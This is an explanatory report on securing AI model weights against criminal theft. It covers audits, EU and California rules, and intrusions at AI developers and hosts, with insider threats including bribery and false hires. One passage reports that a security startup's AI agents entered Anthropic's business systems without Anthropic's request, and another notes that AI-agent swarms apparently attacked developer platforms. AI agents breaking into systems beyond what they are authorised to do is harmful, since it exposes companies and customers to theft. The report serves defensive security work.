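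Fabricated SOC 2 reports affect AI developers mainly as buyers. SL2 requires the security team to review every new supplier, and the quickest way is to ask for a SOC 2 report. A developer that accepted a fabricated one could give a badly protected supplier access to its code or cloud accounts and believe that it had met the requirement. If a supplier will hold any key or token that could help someone reach the weights, the team can look up the audit firm's licence, check whether the tests mention the supplier's actual systems, and ask to speak to the auditor. A report that lists no control failures at a very small company, such as one with twelve people, is also worth checking more closely.

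### The EU's duty to protect weights

Customers can choose not to ask about weights, but EU law has required protection for the most capable models since 2 August 2025. Article 55 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The requirement applies to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers who train elsewhere.

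The act doesn't define "adequate". The European Commission's Recital 115, an explanatory passage of the act, says protection should last for the model's whole lifecycle and mentions model theft. In principle, this closes the gap in the lab.example audits, because a checkpoint on a research cluster is part of that lifecycle.

The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI. A developer can show that it complies with the act by signing the code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

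A signatory to the code first writes down which attackers it intends to stop. The list must include "non-state external threats", insiders and any other attackers it expects given what its models can do. Criminal gangs are non-state threats, but the code doesn't divide attackers by skill or budget, so a developer that prepared for opportunists and one that prepared for a syndicate with $1 million could both claim to have covered non-state threats.

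The code doesn't require any of RAND's levels either. Signatories must explain how far their measures match international standards or other guidance, and the code gives the RAND report as an example of such guidance. Its own list of measures mixes several levels:

| Measure in the code | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor login, with no mention of phishing resistance | SL1 |
| Regular software updates, with no deadline | Looser than SL1 |
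| 256-bit encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a security chip | SL2 |
| Outside security reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate | Looser than SL2, which always requires one |
| A register of every device and location that stores weights | Stricter than SL2, which allows untracked copies |
| Periodic tests of employees' integrity | SL4 |
| Confidential computing "as appropriate" | SL4 |

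The register is the most useful addition to the baseline, because a company that keeps one properly can say how many copies of its weights exist. Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO certificate shows this. The code also requires an alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and a review at least every six months of who and what may access them. The login rule is weaker, since passcodes sent by text message would satisfy it.

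Signatories to the code may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, if they justify it, and they can introduce the measures in stages as their models become more capable. Their security commitment also doesn't apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. If open models stay only a few months behind closed ones, a closed model could lose the code's protection within a year of its release. That makes sense for public safety, because a criminal could download a better model for free, but the theft could still cost the developer a great deal.

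### Who checks in Europe

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under the code, a developer gives the office a Model Report by the time the model is released, though the office can allow up to 15 more business days. The report describes the attackers the developer aims to stop, its security measures, and how they would stop those attackers. It also includes any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. The developer updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed.

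This gives the AI Office more information than any customer gets. But it is still mostly the developer's own account, and even a good description of a weight store doesn't test whether someone could break into it.

The Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce the rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, request access to models or order a recall. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In June 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the act, on high-risk AI systems such as those used in education and the courts.

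Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that regulators have the money and technical skill to supervise AI agents. Checking the security of weights also takes scarce skills, and developers compete to hire the experts who could find a forgotten checkpoint on a research cluster. For the next few years, the act will probably do more to get developers' defences documented than to get them tested.

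### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum for that security, so a developer could comply by accurately describing an SL1 system.

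The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. Nobody routinely audits the security measures, so a violation may be discovered only after a theft or if an employee reports it. The law protects some employees who report violations.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best commitment from the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria cover risk management in general, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer's weights are badly protected. The researchers also assessed only the written frameworks,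 not the companies' actual practices.

Stelling and colleagues' more important finding for SB 53 is that many frameworks contain phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. They also note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. As with patch deadlines in a SOC 2 audit, a company takes less risk by committing to less. If a developer promises hardware keys for every access to the weights, a single exception breaks that promise, whereas it could hardly break a promise of "appropriate access controls".

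SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a gang copied a model and demanded a ransom, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to tell the state.

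## What have intrusions at AI companies shown about the baselines?

Because SB 53 rarely requires a developer to report stolen weights, outsiders learn about intrusions mostly from what companies and thieves choose to disclose. Six incidents between November 2025 and October 2026 give some idea of how baseline controls work in practice. In most of them, the intruders got in through another company's software or service. In one incident, intruders reached customers' weights at a company that hosts other companies' models.

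### The record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, found "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. There may still have been thefts that victims kept quiet or never noticed. The finding also doesn't cover leaks by people who already had the files, as when Meta's Llama weights became public in 2023 after Meta had given them to researchers.

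No frontier developer appears to have confirmed a theft since then. The closest case was at Fireworks AI, which disclosed in November 2026 that intruders had reached "incomplete model weights" in some customers' accounts.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A developer may never notice a theft, especially if the thief used a valid account, because the theft may look like a researcher opening a model in the logs.

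A developer that notices an intrusion may not tell the public. Companies announce most breaches because the law requires them to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, and weights generally don't count as personal data. In early 2023 an intruder broke into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public didn't learn of it until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. OpenAI had decided not to announce the breach because no customer information was involved, and the same reasoning would apply to a theft of weights.

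Thieves also have reasons to keep quiet. Someone who runs a stolen model privately gains nothing by announcing it, and an extortionist whose victim pays has usually promised silence. Thefts are most likely to become public when the thief posts the files for fun or the victim refuses to pay.

Still, the empty record is some evidence of how common theft is. If each theft had a 30% chance of becoming public, three thefts would all stay hidden about a third of the time, but ten would do so less than 3% of the time. So a handful of unknown thefts is quite possible, but dozens would be surprising unless thefts almost never become public.

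### Getting in through a supplier

In a supply chain attack, criminals reach a company through software or a service it trusts. They may put malware in a package the company installs, steal a key the company gave to a supplier, or take data the supplier holds.

RAND's odds for tampering with outside code apply to an operation against a single company. A poisoned package can reach thousands of companies at once, so even if it worked at only one in a thousand, an attacker who reached 10,000 would have ten victims. An AI developer can easily be one of them even if the attacker never targeted it.

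The baseline's main defences here are a reputation check at SL1 and a security review at SL2. Both are most useful before the company starts to rely on a supplier, and much less useful if a supplier with a good reputation is later breached.

The breach at Mixpanel in November 2025 is a mild example. Mixpanel sells software that shows companies how people use their websites, and OpenAI used it on the site for developers who build on its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), criminals used a phishing text message to get into some of Mixpanel's systems. Mixpanel detected the intrusion on November 8 and gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen dataset on November 25. OpenAI told the public the next day.

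The dataset contained names, email addresses, locations, and technical details such as the person's browser, but no prompts or payment details. OpenAI later corrected *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) to add that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users, including people who had written to its help centre.

The theft from Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier, didn't put OpenAI's model weights at risk, because Mixpanel didn't hold them. But the stolen list of people who build on OpenAI's models could help someone send them convincing phishing messages. Hardware keys for OpenAI's own staff couldn't have prevented the theft, because the phishing took place at Mixpanel. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would set stricter security requirements for its suppliers.

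### The TanStack worm

In May 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP put malware into TanStack, a popular collection of free code for building websites. The group published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages that programmers had good reason to trust and that would all have passed a reputation check.

The malware was a worm, so it could spread without further help from the criminals:

1. A programmer's computer or a build system installs a poisoned release.
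2. The malware searches the machine for credentials, such as keys to code repositories and cloud accounts, and sends them to the criminals.
3. If one of the credentials allows the holder to publish packages, the worm publishes poisoned releases of those packages too.
4. Other companies install these releases, and the cycle starts again.

Malware in a new version of a trusted package can infect a company's systems without any employee making a mistake. Installing updates is ordinary work, and often a program does it automatically. Phishing drills therefore don't help, and security keys don't either, because the malware looks for machine credentials that work without them.

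#### OpenAI

The worm reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the worm got into a limited number of code repositories those employees could open and took a small amount of "credential material". The company found no evidence that the attackers reached user data, its production systems or its intellectual property, which would include the weights. It cut off the affected devices, ended the employees' sessions, replaced every credential in those repositories and hired an outside firm to investigate.

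The repositories also contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. A signing certificate lets a computer check that an app comes from its stated maker, so a criminal with a copy could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had done this. It arranged for new Mac apps signed with the old certificate to be blocked, and gave Mac users until June 12 to update.

After an earlier attack through a package called Axios, OpenAI had begun setting its computers to block packages below a minimum age, but the two infected devices didn't yet have the new settings. The company says those settings would have prevented the download. Partial coverage is a common problem with baseline controls. If a company with 5,000 computers has protected 99% of them, a worm can still infect the other 50. Prompt patching, which the baseline does require, would not have kept the worm out.

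Least privilege seems to have limited the damage. The malware could open only what the two employees could, which was a small part of OpenAI's code. If either of them had been able to read the weights from the same device, the attackers might have stolen those too. But OpenAI published its account on May 13, within days of the attack, and nobody outside the company can check how complete it is.

#### Mistral

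At the French developer Mistral, the worm reached the third step. The company's advisory, Mistral (2026), describes ten poisoned releases of the packages that customers use to connect their programs to its models. Nine couldn't run their malicious code because it depended on a missing file. The tenth worked and collected credentials from Linux computers that loaded it.

The poisoned releases were available for about three hours each. A customer whose systems delayed installing new packages by a day would have avoided them all. Mistral traced the problem to one developer's device, found no impact on its own infrastructure, and closed the investigation on May 14.

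TeamPCP made a more dramatic claim, offering about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for sale at $25,000. In its advisory, Mistral neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had stolen code. Both accounts could be true, because a programmer's computer can hold copies of many repositories or the keys to download them, so thieves could have taken code without breaking into Mistral's servers. But criminals who sell data have good reason to exaggerate, and the offer alone doesn't prove that TeamPCP had the repositories.

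At that price, each repository would have cost about $56. This is very little for a leading AI developer's private code, and suggests that the sellers either had less than they claimed or didn't expect many buyers. Code repositories rarely contain the weights of a large model, which are usually stored separately. Stolen code could still help with a later theft, since it may show where the weights are and how programs load them, and it may contain keys that still work.

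### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks runs open-weight models for other companies and lets them train their own versions. It has more than 10,000 customers. Investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), so it had money for security.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes both breaches, based on the company's bulletins. On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had used them to read settings for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Customers had stored secrets in these settings, including keys and tokens for their other systems. By mid-November, Fireworks still hadn't said how the intruder got the internal credentials.

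The second breach came through a supplier. On October 23, a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had a security incident. The next day, an intruder used that incident to reach the machines and run a program on them, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that tens of thousands of files were involved.

Greig reported that investigators from Palo Alto Networks attributed the first breach to a well-known group that steals for money. The group sells stolen access to language models, a trade known as LLMjacking. No published evidence shows whether the group is closer to an opportunist or a syndicate in RAND's terms, since its being well known doesn't show how much effort it put into attacking Fireworks. Fireworks didn't say who was behind the second breach.

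According to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25. In response, the company replaced credentials and service accounts, removed excessive access rights, separated parts of its network, restricted access to storage and improved its logs. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment.

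Most of these repairs resemble SL2 measures. They suggest that some of Fireworks' access rights had been too broad, though after a breach companies tend to tighten every control they can, including those that worked.

### Did the intruders get customers' weights?

Fireworks said in its first bulletin, in October, that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. A month later, in its November 9 update, it reported that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited number of accounts.

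Reports disagree about which breach exposed the weights. Claims Journal, which carried a Bloomberg article, attributes the exposure to the first breach, while KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) attributes it to the second. The lesson depends on which account is correct, because the first breach would point to the company's own credentials and the second to a supplier.

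The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous, and might mean that the intruder got only some of a model's files. A model with missing layers is normally useless, because each layer works on the output of the one before. But Fireworks' customers mostly train versions of open-weight models, whose original files anyone can download. A thief who had most of a customer's version could try to fill the gaps from the original. The result might work fairly well, because fine-tuning often changes the weights only a little.

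It might instead mean that training wasn't finished, which is how the Chinese report translates it. The files would then be checkpoints, which could still be valuable if they came from late in training. The public accounts don't establish which reading is right, which customers' weights were involved, or whether anyone copied the files out.

Even so, this is the closest recorded case to criminals stealing weights, and it happened at a host rather than at the company that developed the original model. The intruders seem to have been looking for keys to sell and found weights in the process. An AI developer that lets another company run its closed model faces the same risk, because the host's controls then matter as much as the developer's.

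### From one supplier to its customers

Uber, Notion and the coding company Cursor have each linked an incident of their own to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

Uber had built a cloud storage area for its supplier Fireworks. On October 7, an intruder used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Alerts often detect unfamiliar accounts or refused requests, and an intruder using a supplier's normal account produces neither. Uber cut the connection after Fireworks warned it on October 9, two days after the intruder read the data.

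The attack went further in Cursor's case, because a key that Cursor had given Fireworks opened a store of records of what coding agents had done for users. Some of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. On October 29, according to David's timeline, Cursor's extension marketplace served a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about 11 hours. The breach at Fireworks, a hosting company, thus led to a second supply chain attack, this time on programmers who had probably never heard of Fireworks.

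KIberblick reports that Fireworks had promised not to keep the Notion data that was stolen, but Notion found during its investigation that Fireworks had kept it. The stolen files included conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Notion estimates that the incident affected fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces.

When a supplier's contract requires it to delete data, the customer usually can't check whether it has. A developer has the same problem when a host promises to delete a model's weights at the end of a contract. The developer depends less on that promise if the host's copies can be decrypted only with a master key that the developer controls and can disable.

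Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) also shows how slowly a customer can learn the facts. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to hold only artificial test data. On November 6, Fireworks said that customer data might be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed the final list. Notion had already disconnected its systems on November 3 and deleted its data at Fireworks the next day, when it still thought no customer was affected.

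Acting on the first warning limited what intruders could take in later intrusions, but it couldn't recover what they had already taken. The decision was also fairly easy for Notion, which could switch off one feature and get its models elsewhere. A developer with no other host for its model would find it much harder to disconnect in response to a vague email.

### Nine platforms in one month

The Fireworks incident was one of many around the same time. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), who work for the cloud security vendor Wiz, counted at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed incidents in October and three more in early November. One victim, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its breach.

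The intruders got in by different routes. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials, Railway suspected its build system, Warp pointed to a supplier, and OpenCode pointed to an old system. The campaign that included the TanStack worm had previously hit Lightning. Three of the companies saw signs that a swarm of AI agents had carried out the attack. At every company that published details, the intruders looked for stored settings containing keys, especially keys to AI models.

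Read and McCarthy followed two stolen keys that companies had given to one of these platforms. Somebody tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. For the next few days, the only traffic was light and came from a program checking that the keys still worked. On the fourth day, somebody put one of them to full use and sent about 800,000 requests in 30 hours before the owner stopped it.

That delay gave the owner four days to replace the key without losing much. A simpler defence would have been to accept the keys only from the platform's addresses, as Okta did with its Salesforce connection. The keys had previously been used mainly from the platform's own servers, and the thieves tested them from a home internet address, so the test would have failed. This restriction wouldn't stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the platform, but it makes keys much harder to resell.

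OpenCode and CommandCode, two of the October victims, thought the intruders wanted access for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Done on a large scale, this can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent it, so the developer has to detect unusual use of the public service.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

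In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic had not asked for the test.

eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) that Anthropic had confirmed a limited intrusion. Anthropic said the AI agents had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

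Each company has an interest in its version, since Cathedral wants attention for its product and Anthropic wants customers to stay calm. But they agree that outsiders got in through a supplier's software, and neither says that the agents reached any weights. This is consistent with a company keeping its office systems separate from the systems that hold its models, but also with agents that never looked for the weights or stopped before finding a way to them.

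The speed of the intrusion is worrying even if the damage was small. RAND assumes an amateur attacker has several days, and this intrusion took less than one. Internal messages are also a good place to look for passwords and keys, which the Salesloft thieves searched for in support cases, so a real criminal could have gone further.

### The six incidents compared

The table leaves out incidents at companies that only use AI, and counts the two Fireworks breaches separately.

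| Incident | Way in | Control that failed or was absent | Control that held | What was taken | Weights reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Mixpanel, November 2025 | A phishing text to the supplier | The supplier's defence against phishing | The supplier held no prompts or payment details | Names, email addresses, locations | No |
| OpenAI, through TanStack, May 2026 | A poisoned package on two staff devices | A waiting period for new packages; credentials kept in code | The two employees could open only some repositories | A few credentials | No evidence, according to OpenAI |
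| Mistral, through TanStack, May 2026 | The worm, on a developer's device | Probably the protection of credentials for publishing packages | Removal of the poisoned releases in about three hours | Unconfirmed; TeamPCP claimed about 450 repositories | No sign; Mistral found no impact on its infrastructure |
| Fireworks, October 6, 2026 | Misused internal credentials | Protection of credentials and, probably, limits on what they opened | Card numbers were never stored | Secrets, billing details, datasets | Yes, incomplete ones, according to Claims Journal |
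| Fireworks, October 24, 2026 | The cloud company that hosted its research machines | Separation of those machines from customer data | Detection on the same day | More customer data | Yes, incomplete ones, according to KIberblick |
| Anthropic, by Cathedral, October 2026 | Third-party software | Unclear, probably control over the supplier's access | Apparently, separation of office systems from the weights | Customer contact details; Cathedral also claims salary records and messages | No, according to Anthropic |

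Some entries in the third column are inferences, because companies rarely publish which control failed. None of the companies had announced which of RAND's levels it met. The incidents therefore can't show whether SL2 works. Thiergart's informal 2025 estimate suggests only that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably near SL2.

Outside software or services played a part in five of the six incidents, and may have in the other. The share among all intrusions is probably lower, because a supplier that is breached has to tell many customers, one of whom usually tells the public, while a developer that loses data through its own mistake can more easily keep it quiet. But even if only a third of intrusions came through suppliers, a review at the start of the contract would offer little protection against them. Limits on what each supplier held and what its keys could access were more useful in these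 cases.

None of the four known intrusions at the three frontier developers reached weights. That is mildly encouraging, but even if half of all such intrusions reached weights, there would be a one in 16 chance that four in a row would fail to. There is also little sign that any of these intruders wanted weights. The worm collected whatever credentials it found, and the Mixpanel thieves took a customer list. A gang that spent months looking for a developer's weights would test the developer's defences much harder, and no such attempt is publicly known.

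## What happens if criminals bribe or pose as an employee?

Some employees already have access to the weights, so criminals can bribe an employee, get one of their own people hired, or take over an employee's account or laptop. SL2 doesn't cover the first two because its threat model excludes insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. The third is an outside attack, which SL2 is supposed to resist, but a criminal who controls a researcher's laptop can send the weight store any request the researcher could.

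### When an outsider becomes an insider

Suppose 100 researchers at lab.example can read the finished weights from their laptops, and the company trusts them not to copy the files out. A criminal who gets malware onto one of the laptops can use the researcher's account on a device the company recognises, and can take the weights if nothing would have stopped the researcher from doing so. By leaving the researchers out of its threat model, the company has also left out anyone who can hack one of them.

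The risk grows with the number of researchers. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a laptop to a criminal, the chance of it happening to at least one of them in a year would be 63% with 100 researchers and 18% with 20.

RAND says that SL3's measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as insiders or get into insiders' devices. It doesn't say this about SL2, but a company without those measures is presumably weaker against outsiders too.

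Anthropic faced this argument in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter security standard called ASL-3. Under the standard, Anthropic promised a high level of protection against most attackers trying to steal weights, including organised criminals and corporate spies. Shortly before the standard took effect, Anthropic narrowed its promise about its own staff to exclude "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who had even temporary access to systems that process the weights, or who could request access.

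Anthropic considered the change minor. Critics replied that the exception might include a large share of the technical staff, since the company hadn't explained which systems it meant. They argued that many criminal groups can hack an ordinary employee, so a company that many insiders could steal from can't also be highly protected against organised crime.

The strength of the criticism depends on how many people the exception covers, which Anthropic didn't publish. An exception for a dozen closely watched people would do little harm to the company's defences against outsiders, but if it covered several hundred, the critics would probably be right.

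### Telling a stolen account from its owner

The company can treat a criminal posing as a researcher differently from the researcher. A criminal who copies a session token to another computer fails a device check. One who works from the researcher's laptop passes that check but still has to wait for the researcher to touch a security key. Working from the laptop also requires running malware on it, which the company can block by allowing only approved programs.

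Behaviour can also distinguish a criminal posing as a researcher from the real one. The criminal has to look for the weights and may try many systems the researcher has never opened. A dishonest researcher gives fewer such signs because they already know where the weights are.

Anthropic listed several defences of this kind in its May 2025 report on ASL-3, including control over the software on employees' devices, limits on outgoing data and approval by two people. The last two can also work against a real employee, so Anthropic had some protection against insiders even though the standard made an exception for them.

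The other defense is to limit who can read the weight files, since most staff don't need to read them to do their work. A criminal who takes over the laptop of an employee without that access can misuse the model, but still has to break into another system to copy the weights.

This is a good reply for a company that has these controls, but SL2 requires only some of them. Its device checks may cover only some devices, and automatic alerts for odd behaviour aren't required until SL3. It also sets no limit on how many people may read the weights. If a company does only what SL2 requires and gives its whole research team read access, the critics' argument mostly holds.

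### Bribery at Coinbase

The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customer records. The theft began in December 2024 and affected 69,461 people. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest, and estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

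The agents needed access to customer records to do their jobs, so a stronger login would have made no difference. Coinbase had noticed some of the improper access months earlier and dismissed the people involved, but it learned the scale of the theft only when the ransom demand arrived. The agents' narrow roles limited the damage, because they could see names, addresses and images of identity documents but not the passwords or private keys that control customers' money.

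According to press reports, one worker at a contractor photographed her screen with her phone. That works for customer records and leaves no trace on the network, but it is useless for weights, because a 500 GB model would take 100 million photographs if each captured five kilobytes of numbers. An employee who takes a bribe for weights has to send the files somewhere or carry them out on a drive, and the company can watch for both.

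Researchers at a leading AI developer are also harder to bribe than support agents, because many earn high salaries and own shares that would lose value if the model leaked. RAND's experts thought amateurs and opportunists were unlikely to succeed with such a bribe. But some people with access to the weights may earn much less, such as a contractor who maintains servers or a technician at a company that hosts the model. A developer that considers only its own researchers will overestimate how much a criminal would have to pay.

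### Open offers to employees

Some criminal groups advertise for insiders. In March 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ used the messaging service Telegram to invite employees of phone companies, software makers and call centres to sell it remote access. In 2025 someone who claimed to represent the Medusa ransomware gang offered the BBC reporter Joe Tidy 15% of any ransom, and later 25%, for access to his work laptop, but he reported the offer.

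In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike said it had dismissed an employee for sharing pictures of a work screen with outsiders. Criminals told reporters that they had agreed to pay the employee $25,000 and had also received login cookies. CrowdStrike said nobody had breached its systems, and the criminals conceded that the company had already cut off the employee's access. If their account is accurate, the employee tried to sell the same kind of session token that infostealers collect.

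Approaching an employee directly is riskier for criminals. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to put malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, and the FBI arrested the man. The bribe he offered was as much as RAND assumes an OC3 group spends on an entire operation.

A company benefits a great deal if its staff report bribe offers. Suppose a gang approaches employees one at a time, and each has a 1% chance of accepting. If 20% would report the offer, the chance that someone accepts before anyone reports an offer is only about 5%. If only 2% would report it, the chance is 33%. SL2's training on how to report suspicious behaviour therefore helps against bribery, even though SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders.

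Criminals can avoid much of this risk by advertising publicly and waiting for a willing employee to write to them. Honest employees then never receive an offer they could report. The criminals only need an employee who has access worth buying and is greedy or angry enough to answer.

### North Korean workers under false names

The best-documented false hires are North Koreans who take remote technology jobs at foreign companies, mainly to earn money for their government. They fall outside criminal theft in the sense used here because a state directs them, but a criminal gang could copy the method:

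1. The worker applies under the identity of a real person, often a stolen one.
2. The worker passes the interviews by video, sometimes with an altered photograph or help from someone else.
3. The employer posts a laptop to an address in its own country, where a paid helper keeps it running.
4. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, so the employer sees a company device on a domestic connection.

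In July 2025, a court sentenced one helper in Arizona to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. US prosecutors say another scheme reached a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment and stole export-controlled files. The FBI has also warned that some workers copy their employers' code and demand money for it after they are discovered.

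The security training company KnowBe4 hired one of these workers in 2024, after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing because the stolen identity belonged to a real American. When the laptop arrived, someone immediately tried to load malware onto it. KnowBe4's security team noticed and isolated the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alert, before the new employee had access to anything important. A worker who just did the job would not have set off that alert. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, such workers typically went unnoticed for about four months.

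Neither baseline list requires a company to vet new staff. A developer can make it much harder for a criminal to pose as a recruit by having new hires collect their laptop and security key in person from someone who attended the interview and checks their identity document. It can also withhold access to the weights during new employees' first months.

RAND's 60-second rule for hardware keys makes it harder for a false employee working from abroad to open the weights. The key has to be plugged into the laptop, so the helper who looks after the laptop would have to touch the key each time. A helper with dozens of laptops might do this once or twice, but doing it every day would be inconvenient.

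### The theft by a Google engineer

The clearest case of an insider at an AI developer is Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models. The government did not accuse him of taking model weights.

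While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He pitched investors an AI supercomputer based on altered copies of Google's designs. In December 2023, shortly before leaving Google, he moved the files from the cloud account to his own computer.

According to the original indictment, Ding avoided attention by copying text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those. The indictment also describes how a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China, which made it look as if he were at work. Google questioned him in December 2023, more than a year and a half after the first uploads.

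Text is much easier to take out unnoticed than weights, but the same slow pace would work for weights too. Copying a 500 GB model over the same 11 months would mean moving only about 1.5 GB a day. A rule that blocks an account after it has read 10 GB of weights would stop this within a week if it counted the total across days, but would never stop it if the count reset each day.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood, and each carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

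The sentence on September 1 was far shorter, at one day less than a year (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). One sentence is little evidence of what a court would do in a case about stolen weights, but an employee weighing a large bribe against the risk of prison may find Ding's sentence less frightening than the maximum.

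### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, where the company found it on September 30. The complaint says cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera until OpenAI installed one, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television.

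The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

The complaint gives no purpose for the recordings. Prosecutors arguing against bail cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), but they have not charged him with working for a government or a criminal group. The case is therefore weak evidence about criminals who want weights. If the allegations are true, it does show that an employee can enter a room that is off limits to him, which SL2's door readers and cameras are supposed to prevent or at least record.

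### What the baseline can still do

The baseline controls that help against an outsider with an employee's account are often useless against the employee.

| Baseline control | Against a criminal using an employee's account | Against an employee with the right to read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | Block logins from elsewhere and slow down malware | None; the employee has the key |
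| Patches and antivirus | Make the laptop harder to infect | None |
| Encryption in storage | None, if the account can decrypt the files | None |
| Narrow roles | Fewer accounts are worth hacking | Fewer people are worth bribing |
| A log that nobody can edit | Shows which account read the weights, though the owner may be innocent | Identifies the thief, usually afterwards |
| Closing leavers' accounts | Removes forgotten accounts | Prevents theft after the last day |

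Limiting employees' access to what their jobs require helps most in both cases, because a criminal who bribes or impersonates someone who can't read the weights still has to attack the company's systems like any outsider. Access also needs to expire when the project that required it ends.

Logs may discourage an employee who plans to stay in the job and the country. They are more useful if staff know the company reads them. But an employee can claim that a criminal took over the account, so investigators also need records from the laptop and door readers to work out who was at the keyboard.

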